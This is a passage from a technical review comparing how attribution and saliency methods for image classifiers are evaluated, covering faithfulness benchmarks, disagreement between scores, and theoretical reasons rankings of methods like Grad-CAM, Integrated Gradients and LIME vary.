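Most of the tests described so far used one score on one or two networks, which makes it hard to tell whether the winning method is good in general or only suits that score. Larger comparisons vary the images, networks and scores, so they can measure how much a ranking depends on each.

### From one image to the next

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) gave an early warning in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that faithfulness scores can be unreliable. Using checks borrowed from psychological testing, they ranked the methods separately on each image and measured how far the rankings agreed.

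Researchers trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and tested plain gradients, gradient times input, DeepSHAP, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP) and an edge detector on 10,000 images. They removed up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels. When they removed the most important pixels first, gradient times input did best if they filled the gaps with the average colour, and DeepSHAP did best if they used random colours. Removing the least important pixels first roughly reversed the order, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition doing best and gradient times input coming last.

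Tomsett and colleagues offer two reasons for the reversal. Edge-like maps give low scores to large areas of flat colour, and removing these areas first has little effect on the network. Gradient times input and DeepSHAP also give negative scores, so removing the lowest-scored pixels first means starting with the most negative ones. Both methods did worse than random removal over all images, but better than random on the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was at most 80%.

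Agreement between images was low. Krippendorff's alpha, which has a maximum of 1, never exceeded 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

The average ranking can be right even when alpha is low. Suppose method A beats method B on 55% of 10,000 images. The standard error is half a percentage point, so chance can't plausibly explain A's lead. But for a clinician looking at a single X-ray, A's map is only slightly more likely than B's to be the better one.

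### How far the scores agree

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, compared 14 scores instead of looking for the best method. They applied them to nine attribution methods and three dummies: random numbers, an edge detector and a blob in the centre of the image. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50 and VGG16, and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with another ResNet-50. (Englebert and another of the researchers had developed one of the nine methods, Poly-CAM, but this matters less in a study of scores.)

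They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of method pairs that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Twelve methods form 66 pairs, so a $\tau$ above 0.9 allows at most three disagreements. Only two pairs of scores reached this level, and neither concerned faithfulness. One pair measures how concentrated a map is, and its $\tau$ ranged from 0.94 to 1.0. The other pair, Max-Sensitivity and its average counterpart, measures a map's stability, and its $\tau$ ranged from 0.88 to 1.0. A tester gains little by calculating both scores in either pair.

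No two faithfulness scores correlated significantly in all three settings. Faithfulness Correlation and Faithfulness Estimate came closest, with a $\tau$ between them of 0.82 and 0.73 on ImageNet. Faithfulness Correlation compares the summed attribution of random sets of pixels with the drop in the model's output when those pixels are removed. Faithfulness Estimate makes much the same comparison for groups of pixels taken in order of importance.

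Scores based on removing whole squares depended less on the replacement value. Selectivity, which removes squares of 14 by 14 pixels, ranked the methods similarly with black, white and two kinds of random filling, with $\tau$ always above 0.85. For pixel flipping, which removes single pixels, $\tau$ sometimes fell below 0.2.

A more basic problem is that no faithfulness score consistently ranked all three dummies near the bottom. Pixel flipping and Selectivity both ranked random numbers highly on ResNet-50, so Selectivity's stability doesn't make it valid. Another score ranked the central blob best on one dataset and worst on another. The blob may deserve some credit, since photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, but random numbers deserve none. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a similar result: Poppi and colleagues built a deliberately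 wrong map, Fake-CAM, that beat leading methods on established scores.

### Seventeen methods and twenty scores

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) responded to such disagreements in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* by using many scores at once. Their benchmark, LATEC, covers 17 methods and 20 scores, of which 11 measure faithfulness, six robustness and three complexity. The image part uses three classifiers (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and the vision transformer DeiT) on ImageNet photographs, retinal scans and aerial images. The benchmark also covers three-dimensional scans and point clouds.

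The researchers tested whether each method's ranks under different scores varied less than random ranks would. The scores usually agreed about Expected Gradients, DeepSHAP and KernelSHAP. For occlusion, gradient times input, Score-CAM and DeepLIFT, they agreed significantly better than chance in only about 27% of cases. A study that uses only one or two scores could therefore make these four methods look good or bad, depending on which scores it uses. Scores can also agree that a method does poorly, as with KernelSHAP on images.

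To get an overall ranking, Klein and colleagues took the median score for every combination of dataset and network, averaged these medians, and ranked the methods separately on each score. They then reported each method's average rank together with the spread of its ranks. These were the main results for faithfulness on images:

- Expected Gradients was consistently among the best, and also did well on robustness.
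- LIME and KernelSHAP did poorly. Their results depended heavily on how the software divided the image into regions.
- Grad-CAM was average on faithfulness but did well on robustness.
- Methods based on a transformer's attention weights ranked very high on some scores and very low on others.

The rankings mostly held across datasets and networks, except for the CAM family and LRP. The rankings changed much more between kinds of data, such as photographs and point clouds. LIME and KernelSHAP did considerably better on point clouds, which have fewer dimensions than photographs. Adding SmoothGrad or VarGrad did not substantially improve faithfulness, although VarGrad had been one of the best methods in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test.

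Klein and colleagues say that none of the 18 related studies they reviewed had examined Expected Gradients, although Lin and colleagues had tested it in 2019.

Averaging many scores reduces the effect of one unusual score, but it does not remove an error that most of them share. Most of LATEC's faithfulness scores replace pixels and measure how the original network responds. If the altered images are unlike the network's training images, many of these scores could be distorted in the same direction.

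### Deleting one patch at a time

In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) fine-tune the network so that images with a missing patch are no longer unfamiliar inputs. They divide each image into a grid of 4 by 4 patches and train for 30 rounds on ImageNet, removing one patch from each image in half of the training set. Because the patch is chosen at random, its position is unrelated to the class.

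The tester deletes each of the 16 patches in turn and records how far the class score falls. If $x^{(m)}$ is the image without patch $m$, the in-domain single deletion score is

$$\mathrm{IDSDS}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Bigl(\Bigl[\sum_{i\in m}\phi_i(x_n)\Bigr]_{m=1}^{16},\ \bigl[f(x_n)-f(x_n^{(m)})\bigr]_{m=1}^{16}\Bigr),$$

where $r$ is the rank correlation between the patches' total attributions and the falls in output.

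With only four patches on the heron photograph, suppose that deleting them lowers the "heron" score by 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.1, and that a map gives them totals of 5, 6, 1 and 2. The map swaps the first two patches and the last two. Every rank is off by one, so the correlation is

$$r=1-\frac{6\times(1+1+1+1)}{4\times(4^2-1)}=0.6.$$

Hesse and colleagues applied the test to ResNet-50 on all the ImageNet validation images. The table also gives results without fine-tuning and results from an ordinary test that removes patches one after another. Higher scores are better in every column.

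| Method | Single deletion, fine-tuned | Single deletion, original network | Successive removal, original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, noise reference | 0.255 | 0.261 | 0.198 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 | 0.537 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.213 | 0.319 | 0.528 |
| Integrated Gradients, average-colour reference | 0.196 | 0.208 | 0.162 |
| LayerCAM | 0.192 | 0.302 | 0.523 |
| RISE | 0.131 | 0.192 | 0.480 |
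| Plain gradient | 0.127 | 0.183 | 0.196 |
| Gradient times input | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.124 |
| Gradient times input with SmoothGrad | −0.005 | −0.006 | 0.188 |

The CAM family led clearly on the original network but lost much of its score after fine-tuning, while the score of Integrated Gradients hardly changed. Part of Grad-CAM's lead in ordinary tests may therefore come from how the network responds to unfamiliar gaps in the images. The method that ranked first after fine-tuning beat Grad-CAM by only 0.019, and its correlation was 0.255, so it was still far from ranking the patches faithfully.

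The ranking of the methods changed little when the researchers varied the test. Rankings from different training runs had a rank correlation of at least 0.996. When the researchers filled the gaps with noise or blur, the correlations with the original ranking were 0.99 and 0.96, respectively. Using 4 or 64 patches instead of 16 gave correlations of 0.93 and 0.90, but with 64 patches most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, so there was little difference between them.

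The sign of the scores also mattered. Replacing scores with their absolute values lowered the top method's result from 0.255 to 0.125 but raised gradient times input from 0.070 to 0.103. When patches were removed one after another, absolute values always did better than signed scores. But when the researchers recalculated the map after each removal, signed scores did better for several methods. The sign of a pixel's score on the intact image may be a poor predictor of its effect once half the image is gone.

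The test defines importance narrowly, as the fall in output when a single patch is deleted. Like occlusion, it can therefore miss evidence that appears in two places. Occlusion with the same 16 patches would score a perfect 1, because its attributions would be those same falls in output. Hesse and colleagues did not include occlusion in their comparison.

Fine-tuning also changes the network, though apparently not by much. It changed the probability ResNet-50 assigned to the correct class by 0.049 on average, compared with an average difference of 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG16.

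### How the network's design affects the score

The score is a rank correlation, so testers can compare it between networks. Most methods did better on VGG16 than on ResNet-50 and worse on a vision transformer. They also did worse on deeper and wider networks. Removing batch normalisation (layers that rescale a network's internal activity) improved the results, and removing the bias terms as well usually improved them further. Maps for the class score were better than maps for the probability.

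Two networks designed to be explainable scored highest with their built-in explanations, B-cos ResNet-50 at 0.314 and BagNet-33 at 0.797. This came with lower accuracy for BagNet-33 (68.4%, compared with 76.9% for the fine-tuned ResNet-50), while B-cos lost only about one percentage point.

BagNet-33 adds up evidence from small windows of the image, so the effect of deleting a patch depends little on the rest of the image. Deleting patches one at a time therefore explains the network's decisions almost completely. BagNet-33's result shows that the network is easy to explain, but not that its explanation method would work on ResNet-50. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) makes a related point about B-cos, whose weights and activation functions differ from those of the networks that the other methods explain.

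### Vision transformers

Hesse and colleagues found that the ranking of methods stayed fairly stable across two convolutional networks and a transformer, and LATEC's results were similar. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) found less stable rankings after testing 13 methods on ResNet-50 and seven newer networks, most of them transformers. The average rank correlation between networks was only 0.35.

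These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the 0.35 comes from a localisation test, which checks whether the brightest point of the map lies inside a box around the object. Grad-CAM succeeded on 98% of images with ResNet-50 but on only 55% with EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a simplified form of attention. A random point would have succeeded on about 61%. This is a good reason to distrust Grad-CAM on that network, but the test measures agreement with a box drawn by a person rather than faithfulness.

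The researchers found no consistent order of methods across the eight networks on Faithfulness Correlation. Their version of the score was very noisy because it used only 20 random sets of 224 features per image. A correlation from 20 unrelated pairs of numbers typically lies about 0.23 from zero, which is close to the spread they observed between images. They also converted all attributions to absolute values first, which removed the signs that signed methods use to predict whether the output will rise or fall.

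Faithfulness Estimate separated the methods somewhat better, but the best method depended on the network. Grad-CAM did best only on ResNet-50, the plain gradient on four networks, and RISE on three. The overall differences were just short of statistical significance after correction for testing several scores.

Rankings also still depend on the choice of replacement. Picard and colleagues repeated their experiment on a vision transformer with nine replacements. Deletion rankings were as unstable as on ResNet-50, and insertion rankings, which had been fairly stable on ResNet-50, varied more.

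### When a method's own developers run the comparison

A method's developers know how to set it up well, and they choose which competitors and scores to include. Methods such as LiMA, AHA and Ra-NEM have a further advantage because they optimise the scores used to rank them. Developers' own comparisons can still be informative, especially when they include controls that isolate the reason for an improvement.

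Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, provide such controls. They compared 15 methods on nine scores, using ResNet-50 and a transformer called PVT-v2-B2 on ImageNet and on photographs of pets and flowers. Their own method, Expected Gaussian Integrated Gradients, averages Integrated Gradients over reference images made of random noise. It came first on seven of the nine scores and second on the other two. The table gives averages over all six combinations of dataset and network:

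| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Gaussian, 16 noise references | 0.090 | 0.458 |
| 16 random paths from one noise reference | 0.099 | 0.417 |
| Expected Gaussian, one noise reference | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| Integrated Gradients along a generator's path | 0.136 | 0.335 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.174 | 0.372 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.203 | 0.302 |
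| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.227 | 0.261 |
| Integrated Gradients, black reference | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Plain gradient, absolute values | 0.280 | 0.346 |

The winner used 16 times as many integration steps as most of its competitors, which nominally used 100. With one noise reference and 100 steps, it still beat ordinary Integrated Gradients on both deletion and insertion, but it beat Expected Gradients only on deletion. Hesse and colleagues, who had no stake in either version, also found that a noise reference worked better than a plain one.

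However, the test may favour noise references, because Integrated Gradients can do better on deletion when its reference matches the colour that replaces deleted pixels. Kavak and Wachinger replace them with the dataset's average colour, which is close to the average of their noise images and far from black. This match can't be the whole explanation, because Expected Gradients uses training images as references, and their average also matches the replacement colour. Repeating the test with black replacements would show how much the match matters.

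Their controls also give evidence against using an image generator to choose the path from the reference to the photograph. Keeping a diffusion model's reference but straightening its path significantly improved the result in 33 of 48 tests and worsened it in three. With another generator, straightening the path improved the result in ten tests and worsened it in 13. Swapping the generated references between photographs improved the deletion score in all 12 settings, so matching a reference to its photograph did not help.

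Kim and colleagues, by contrast, kept the usual endpoints of Integrated Gradients and changed only the path. Their Spectral Integrated Gradients, published in May 2026, splits the difference between photograph and reference into components:

$$x-x'=\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$$

The path first adds the largest components, which usually hold the broad shapes, and then adds fine texture and noise. Kim and colleagues report cleaner maps and better scores than existing path-based methods on several image datasets. They also caution that a path can be mathematically optimal without making the explanation faithful. Kavak and Wachinger did not test this path, so their results don't contradict the reported improvements. Running straight and spectral paths from the same noise references would show whether the spectral path still helps when the reference is good.

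Summary scores can hide mixed results in other developers' comparisons. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) introduced BiCAM for vision transformers and scored it by removing patches from most to least important, then in the reverse order, and subtracting the area under one curve from the area under the other. BiCAM led on ImageNet with 0.382, ahead of AGCAM (0.369), LRP (0.340) and attention rollout (0.269). But AGCAM did slightly better on the test that removed the most important patches first, scoring 0.161 to BiCAM's 0.165, where lower is better. *DeepFaith* (2025) gives its method an average rank of 3.4 over ten scores in one task, compared with 8.5 for occlusion, although occlusion had the better Faithfulness Estimate, 0.602 compared with 0.475.

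### The studies side by side

The table separates comparisons by outsiders from those that include a method developed by the researchers themselves.

| Study | Model and images | Test | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside comparisons** | | | | |
| Tomsett and colleagues | Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Removal, most important pixels first | Gradient times input or DeepSHAP, depending on the replacement | Edge detector |
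| Klein and colleagues | Three networks, three image collections | Ranks on 11 faithfulness scores | Expected Gradients | LIME and KernelSHAP among the worst |
| Hesse and colleagues | Fine-tuned ResNet-50, ImageNet | Single deletion | Integrated Gradients with a noise reference | Gradient times input with SmoothGrad |
| Gevaert and colleagues | ResNet-18, ImageNet | Impact Coverage | Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP | Fine methods as a group |
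| Nishankar and colleagues | Eight networks, ImageNet | Faithfulness Estimate | Plain gradient, RISE or Grad-CAM, depending on the network | Depends on the network |
| Poolpol and colleagues | Transformer, breast MRI | Deletion with attention masking | Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout | Random removal |
| **Own method included** | | | | |
| Lin and colleagues (2019) | ResNet-50, 410 ImageNet photographs | Impact Score | GSInquire | LIME |
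| Kavak and Wachinger | ResNet-50 and PVT-v2-B2, three image collections | Deletion with average colour | Expected Gaussian Integrated Gradients | Plain gradient |
| *What Helps—and What Hurts* | Vision transformer, ImageNet | Removal in both orders | BiCAM | Attention rollout |

The scores behind different rows can't be compared, since some are shares of images and others are correlations or areas under a curve. Even deletion scores for the same method can differ greatly. Integrated Gradients scored 0.065 on ResNet-50 in Zhang and McMillan's experiment but averaged 0.264 in Kavak and Wachinger's, which used different images, networks and settings.

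A method's rank in one study doesn't carry over to another either, because each study compared a different set of methods. Kavak and Wachinger left out LIME, RISE, occlusion and ordinary Grad-CAM, so their top method wasn't tested against the methods that lead several of the other rows. Results for BagNet-33 and B-cos don't belong in the same ranking as results for ResNet-50, because the networks being explained are different. Lin and colleagues' row is the hardest to compare with the others, because the sizes of the removed regions are unknown.

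It is safer to compare how the same two methods rank against each other in different studies. Expected Gradients beat LIME in both Lin and colleagues' experiment and LATEC, although the two studies used different scores and competing methods. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients have no consistent order. Hesse and colleagues reversed their order on a single network by changing the reference image and fine-tuning the network on photographs with one missing patch.

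A high ranking also doesn't guarantee that people will find a method helpful. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that deletion, insertion and μFidelity scores all poorly predicted how useful a method was in practice. On ImageNet, none of the attribution methods it tested helped people more than having no explanation.

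## Why methods succeed or fail on these tests

Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients each do best in some comparisons and badly in others. Much of this variation comes from how the methods and tests work. The table lists six causes and separates proofs from measurements and conjectures. A proof shows that an effect can occur, but only measurements show how much it matters in trained networks.

| Cause | Proved | Measured | Conjectured |
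|---|---|---|---|
| The method and the test alter the input in similar ways | No linear explanation fits a nonlinear model under every kind of change | On tabular data and handwritten digits | How much it shapes the rankings on photographs |
| Redundant evidence | Removing one of two sufficient parts changes nothing | With artificial patches | How often it matters on ordinary photographs |
| Grain of the map | Nothing | Coarse and fine maps do well on different tests | That grain itself causes this |
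| Saturation and the reference image | A gradient can be zero for an input that matters | The reference changes results considerably | How often saturation spoils a ranking |
| LIME's settings | Too few copies leave the fit undetermined | Different superpixels give different maps | That the settings explain its failure on adversarial patches |
| Maps that trace edges | Some methods partly reconstruct the image | Some maps barely change when the network is randomised | How much this raises scores on patch tests |

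### When a method and a test alter the input in the same way

Eight methods have more in common than their formulas suggest. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that each one fits a linear formula $g$ to the model's behaviour on altered copies of the input $x_0$:

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\bigl[\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)\bigr].$$

Here $\xi$ is a random alteration, and $\ell$ measures how far $g$ is from the model $f$ on the altered copy, in either their outputs or their gradients. The weights of the best formula are the attribution scores. The methods differ in $\ell$ and in the alterations, which Han and colleagues call the neighbourhood:

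| Alteration | Method |
|---|---|
| Add noise to every feature | SmoothGrad with signed gradients; C-LIME, a variant of LIME |
| Add noise that shrinks towards zero | Plain gradient |
| Multiply the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1 | Integrated Gradients with a zero reference |
| Multiply it by a factor very close to 1 | Gradient times input |
| Switch off random sets of features | LIME, KernelSHAP |
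| Switch off one feature at a time | Occlusion |

If the model is not linear, no linear formula can match it everywhere. Take the linear formula whose largest error over all possible inputs is smallest, and call that error $d$. Han and colleagues proved that every linear explanation, however accurate in its own neighbourhood, has a largest error of at least $d$ in some other neighbourhood. They call this a "no free lunch" theorem. They prove it by taking the input on which the explanation is most wrong and building a neighbourhood that includes it.

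The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because the worst input may look nothing like a photograph and the proof doesn't show that a rival method would do better on it. The experiments are more useful for explaining rankings. Han and colleagues trained networks to predict life expectancy from national statistics and repayment from credit applications, then altered the features that each method ranked highest or lowest. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when the test replaced features with zeros. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when the test added noise. The data were tables with 20 and 24 features, not images, but the plain gradient's good results on small adversarial perturbations fit the same pattern.

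Researchers disagree about which kind of change to the input an explanation should describe. For a linear model, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the model's weights, while the other five methods return each weight times its input. Han and colleagues count only the weights as recovering the model, and recommend methods that return them for continuous data. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, argue that users usually want the weights multiplied by the inputs. In their example, a model predicts future capital as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another, and someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The weights show that the next dollar should go into the second investment. Multiplying by the inputs gives $105,000 and $10,000, so the first investment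 accounts for most of the capital. Removal tests measure this kind of contribution, while tests that add equal noise to every feature measure the effect of equal changes, which the weights describe.

Which method does best also depends on how many pixels are removed. Ancona and colleagues compared single-pixel occlusion with Integrated Gradients on a handwritten digit, setting pixels to zero in each method's order of importance. Occlusion's ranking lowered the output faster for about the first 20 pixels, after which Integrated Gradients did better. Occlusion scores each pixel by the effect of removing it alone, whereas the scores of Integrated Gradients add up to the effect of removing all the pixels.

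Ancona and colleagues defined a property called Sensitivity-n, which requires the scores of any $n$ features to add up to the effect of removing them together. Occlusion satisfies it when $n=1$, and Integrated Gradients satisfies it when $n$ is the total number of features. They proved that none of the five methods they compared satisfies it for every $n$ unless the model is linear, because one score per feature can't describe how features interact. In their experiments on images and text, the correlation between occlusion's scores and the measured effect of removing features fell steadily as $n$ grew.

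This account leaves out Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and DeepLIFT, which Han and colleagues could not express as linear fits of this kind. It therefore can't explain why Grad-CAM does well on some tests and badly on others.

### Redundant evidence

Suppose an image contains two birds and a network's score for "heron" is $\max(x_1,x_2)$, where each input is 1 if the corresponding bird is visible and 0 if it is hidden. When both are visible, hiding either one leaves the score at 1, so occlusion gives both birds zero. Shapley values give each ½, because whichever bird is added first raises the score by 1 and the other adds nothing. The gradient is undefined when the inputs are equal, but if $x_1$ is even slightly larger, the gradient and Integrated Gradients with a zero reference both give all the credit to $x_1$.

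*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* describes Shapley values as a form of occlusion that hides many patterns of features instead of one feature at a time, and the extra patterns affect how well the method does on these tests.

To see how redundancy affects removal scores, add some weaker evidence that has no substitute, such as the reeds:

$$f=\max(x_1,x_2)+0.2\,x_3.$$

At $(1,1,1)$, with $x_1$ negligibly larger, the output is 1.2. The table shows what happens when a tester removes or restores the inputs in each method's order.

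| Method | Scores | Order | Fall after one removal | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0, 0, 0.2 | $x_3,x_1,x_2$ | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Shapley values | ½, ½, 0.2 | $x_1,x_2,x_3$ | 0 | 0.47 | 1.07 |
| Gradient, Integrated Gradients | 1, 0, 0.2 | $x_1,x_3,x_2$ | 0 | 0.73 | 1.13 |

Each method in the table does best on one test. Occlusion finds the only input whose removal has an effect by itself. Shapley values rank both birds first, so deletion soon hides them both. The gradient's order does best on insertion because, once one bird is visible, restoring the other adds nothing. The results differ even though the tests work correctly and the model has no noise and receives no unfamiliar inputs.

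In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) created redundant evidence for a network trained on ImageNet by optimising two patches on a background of random noise so that either patch alone produced the same output as both together. They then measured the correlation, across images, between the attributions inside the two patches. In a separate experiment, one patch drove the output, and they optimised the other to have no effect on it. The last column gives the idle patch's share of the total attribution.

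| Method | Correlation between redundant patches (higher is better) | Attribution on the idle patch (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.703 | 0.704 |
| Plain gradient | 0.310 | 0.835 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.243 | 0.135 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.221 | 1.03 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.212 | 0.534 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.571 | 0.452 |
| Extremal perturbations | −0.680 | 0.047 |

Guided Backpropagation came first, but this means little because the method also marked patches that had no effect. The extremal perturbations method searches for a small region that preserves the output, and one patch is enough. In Khakzar and colleagues' example images, it marks only one. But the correlation makes this problem look worse than it is. The method fixes the total area it marks, so marking more of one patch leaves less for the other, and the correlation would be negative even if the split were nearly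 equal.

*MinShap* (2026) treats giving credit to redundant features as a flaw when the goal is to choose a small set of features. In its example with three variables, the second and third are each the previous variable plus noise, and the outcome depends directly only on the third. The first two add no information about the outcome once the third is known, yet they still get positive Shapley values.

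### Coarse and fine maps

A coarse map can cover a whole object but can't separate important pixels from their neighbours. Suppose a network recognises a heron by a stripe of 100 pixels, all within one cell of Grad-CAM's 7 by 7 grid. The cell covers 1,024 pixels of the photograph, so if Grad-CAM marks the right cell and the tester removes 100 pixels from it, only about 10 of them will belong to the stripe. If the tester instead uses a fine map that ranks the stripe first, removing 100 pixels removes the whole stripe. Once the tester has removed as many pixels as the cell contains, the stripe is gone with either map.

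As the retraining tests suggested, coarse maps can do better when neighbouring pixels repeat the same evidence. Impact Coverage may also favour coarse maps, because it counts every pixel of the patch equally.

Gevaert and colleagues' data include a close to controlled comparison of grain, between Integrated Gradients and XRAI, which averages Integrated Gradients over segments. On the colour photographs, XRAI behaved like the other coarse methods. This suggests that grain matters even when the underlying scores come from a fine method, but the researchers did not test whether grain itself explains why the two groups of methods do well on different tests.

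Other results suggest that grain is only part of the explanation. Grad-CAM's coarse maps come from a late layer, where the network may already have discarded irrelevant detail. Khakzar and colleagues applied Grad-CAM++ to four stages of a ResNet. Its relative attribution on the idle patch was 0.453 at the last stage but between 0.815 and 0.906 at the earlier ones, where the maps are finer. The difference could come from the finer grid or from the earlier stages' features. Averaging the early maps over larger squares would help separate these two causes, because it would make the maps coarser without changing the features.

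Zhang and colleagues also found that enlarging Grad-CAM's grid to the size of the image blurred the map and reduced its precision on their hand-built network. They knew which pixels mattered to that network, so the lower precision reflected a real error in the map and not just a mismatch with the test.

### Saturation and the reference image

The plain gradient can miss an important input where the output is saturated. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, points out that Guided Backpropagation has the same flaw.

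The gradient can rank inputs in the wrong order for a removal test when the model's output has saturated, meaning that it no longer responds to small changes in an input. Take $f=\min(x_1,1)+0.5x_2$ at $(2,1)$. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 1, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 0.5, so a removal test should rank $x_1$ first. The gradient is 0 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, which puts $x_2$ first. Integrated Gradients with a zero reference gives 1 and 0.5, because it averages gradients along the path from zero to the input, including the part where the output still rises with $x_1$. If the test changed each input only slightly, the gradient's order would be correct.

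The plain gradient ranks pixels in the wrong order when some units inside the network are saturated and others aren't. A highly confident prediction doesn't cause this by itself. With two classes, the gradient of the winning probability $p$ is the gradient of the difference between the class scores, multiplied by $p(1-p)$. That factor is about 0.20 at 72% confidence and 0.001 at 99.9%, but it is the same for every pixel, so it doesn't change their order. The comparisons covered so far don't separate the effect of saturation from that of noisy gradients, so how much saturation contributes to the plain gradient's poor results is unknown.

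Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion avoid the flat part by comparing the image with a reference, but their results depend on the reference chosen. On the hand-built colour network, Zhang and colleagues replaced a black reference with the true background, a dark grey that is almost black, and both occlusion and Integrated Gradients became much more precise. Occlusion still made errors, partly because its window didn't fit the coloured patches. On ImageNet photographs, changing the reference made Integrated Gradients highlight different objects.

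Ordinary photographs have no true background value, and a reference that suits one test may not suit another. The scores add up to the effect of removing all the pixels when the tester's replacement value equals the method's reference, but not otherwise.

### LIME's superpixels and samples

If a superpixel contains half a heron's beak and some water, LIME gives both the same score. Zhang and colleagues compared two common segmentation programs, Quickshift and Felzenszwalb, and found that LIME's explanations depend on the segmentation. They point out that LIME requires pixels to be grouped in advance, although which pixels belong together is part of what a user wants to find out.

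Smaller superpixels would fit the evidence better but need more samples. In a simple version of LIME with equal weights, no penalty and each superpixel visible half the time, the standard error of one coefficient is about

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt n},$$

where $n$ is the number of altered copies and $\sigma$ is the typical distance between the model's output and the fitted formula. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.2. With 1,000 copies, the standard error is about 0.013, so a beak with a coefficient of 0.15 stands out clearly. If the software splits the beak into ten superpixels with coefficients of 0.015 each, they are barely larger than the error. Restoring the original ratio takes about 100,000 copies.

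With very few copies, the formula can fit perfectly and still be meaningless. Fifty superpixels require 51 coefficients, including the constant, so many different formulas can fit 40 copies perfectly, and LIME's penalty determines which one it uses. Han and colleagues note that, as far as they know, LIME software doesn't test the formula on copies left out of the fit. Such a test is routine elsewhere in machine learning and would show when a formula had only fitted chance patterns.

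The formula for the error follows from standard statistics, and Vu and colleagues saw the expected improvement on a photograph when they used more copies. Using too few copies may also have caused LIME's very low scores on adversarial patches, but this is still a conjecture.

### Maps that trace edges

Some maps show the outlines in a photograph because of how the method works, regardless of what the network has learned. Han and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis concluding that Guided Backpropagation and deconvolution produce maps that don't depend on the model. Methods that multiply by the input have a milder version of this problem. If random numbers $r_i$ replace the gradients, the scores $r_ix_i$ are still zero wherever the image is black, so a white digit on a black background remains visible.

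Khakzar and colleagues tested whether a method's map depends on the class being explained. They optimised a patch that affected one class but not another, then measured the correlation between the amounts of attribution each class's map placed on the patch. The correlation was 0.979 for Guided Backpropagation, 0.934 for DeepSHAP, 0.759 for Integrated Gradients and only 0.050 for Grad-CAM.

The parameter-randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues checks for this problem by randomising the network instead of changing the class. Gevaert and colleagues applied it to eight datasets, randomising the whole network and counting an absolute rank correlation above 0.2 between the old and new maps as a failure. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed on every dataset, while the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients had low correlations on all eight. Gradient times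 input and Integrated Gradients can pass even if an outline remains visible, because random gradients change the signs of the scores, and a picture of absolute values hides these changes.

Later work found several reasons why the result of this test can mislead:

- The outcome can depend on the task the network learned, as Yona and Greenfeld argued. XRAI's different results on different datasets support them.
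- After partial randomisation, channels with strong activity may still contribute strongly to the output. Gevaert and colleagues attribute this point to Binder and colleagues (2023), and randomised the whole network because of it. It also weakens the case against SmoothGrad from the crop-disease network, where only the last layers were random.
- Noisy maps have an advantage, according to Hedström and colleagues (2023), because unrelated noise gives the lowest similarity. A program that printed new random numbers each time would pass.

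These criticisms show that a method can fail even when its maps depend on the network, and that passing is weak evidence in its favour. They are consistent with the view that a useful map should depend on the network.

A method's result on the randomisation test is also a poor predictor of how well it will do on other tests. Gevaert and colleagues found very little correlation between randomisation results and Impact Coverage on the larger photographs. Nobody has measured how much edge tracing raises any method's coverage.

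### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some widely used methods can't guarantee correct answers about how a model behaves near an input. The theorems cover methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its output for the reference, or its average output if there are several references.
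- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values have both properties. Occlusion and the plain gradient lack completeness, so the main theorem doesn't apply to them.

The theorem also has two conditions. First, the reference, or at least some of the references, must lie outside the range of feature values the user is asking about. Second, the possible models must be varied enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

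Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output, and decides by looking at its score. Specificity is the probability of correctly recognising the first case, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly recognising the second, each for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1.$$

Tossing a coin gives ½ for each, which already adds up to 1.

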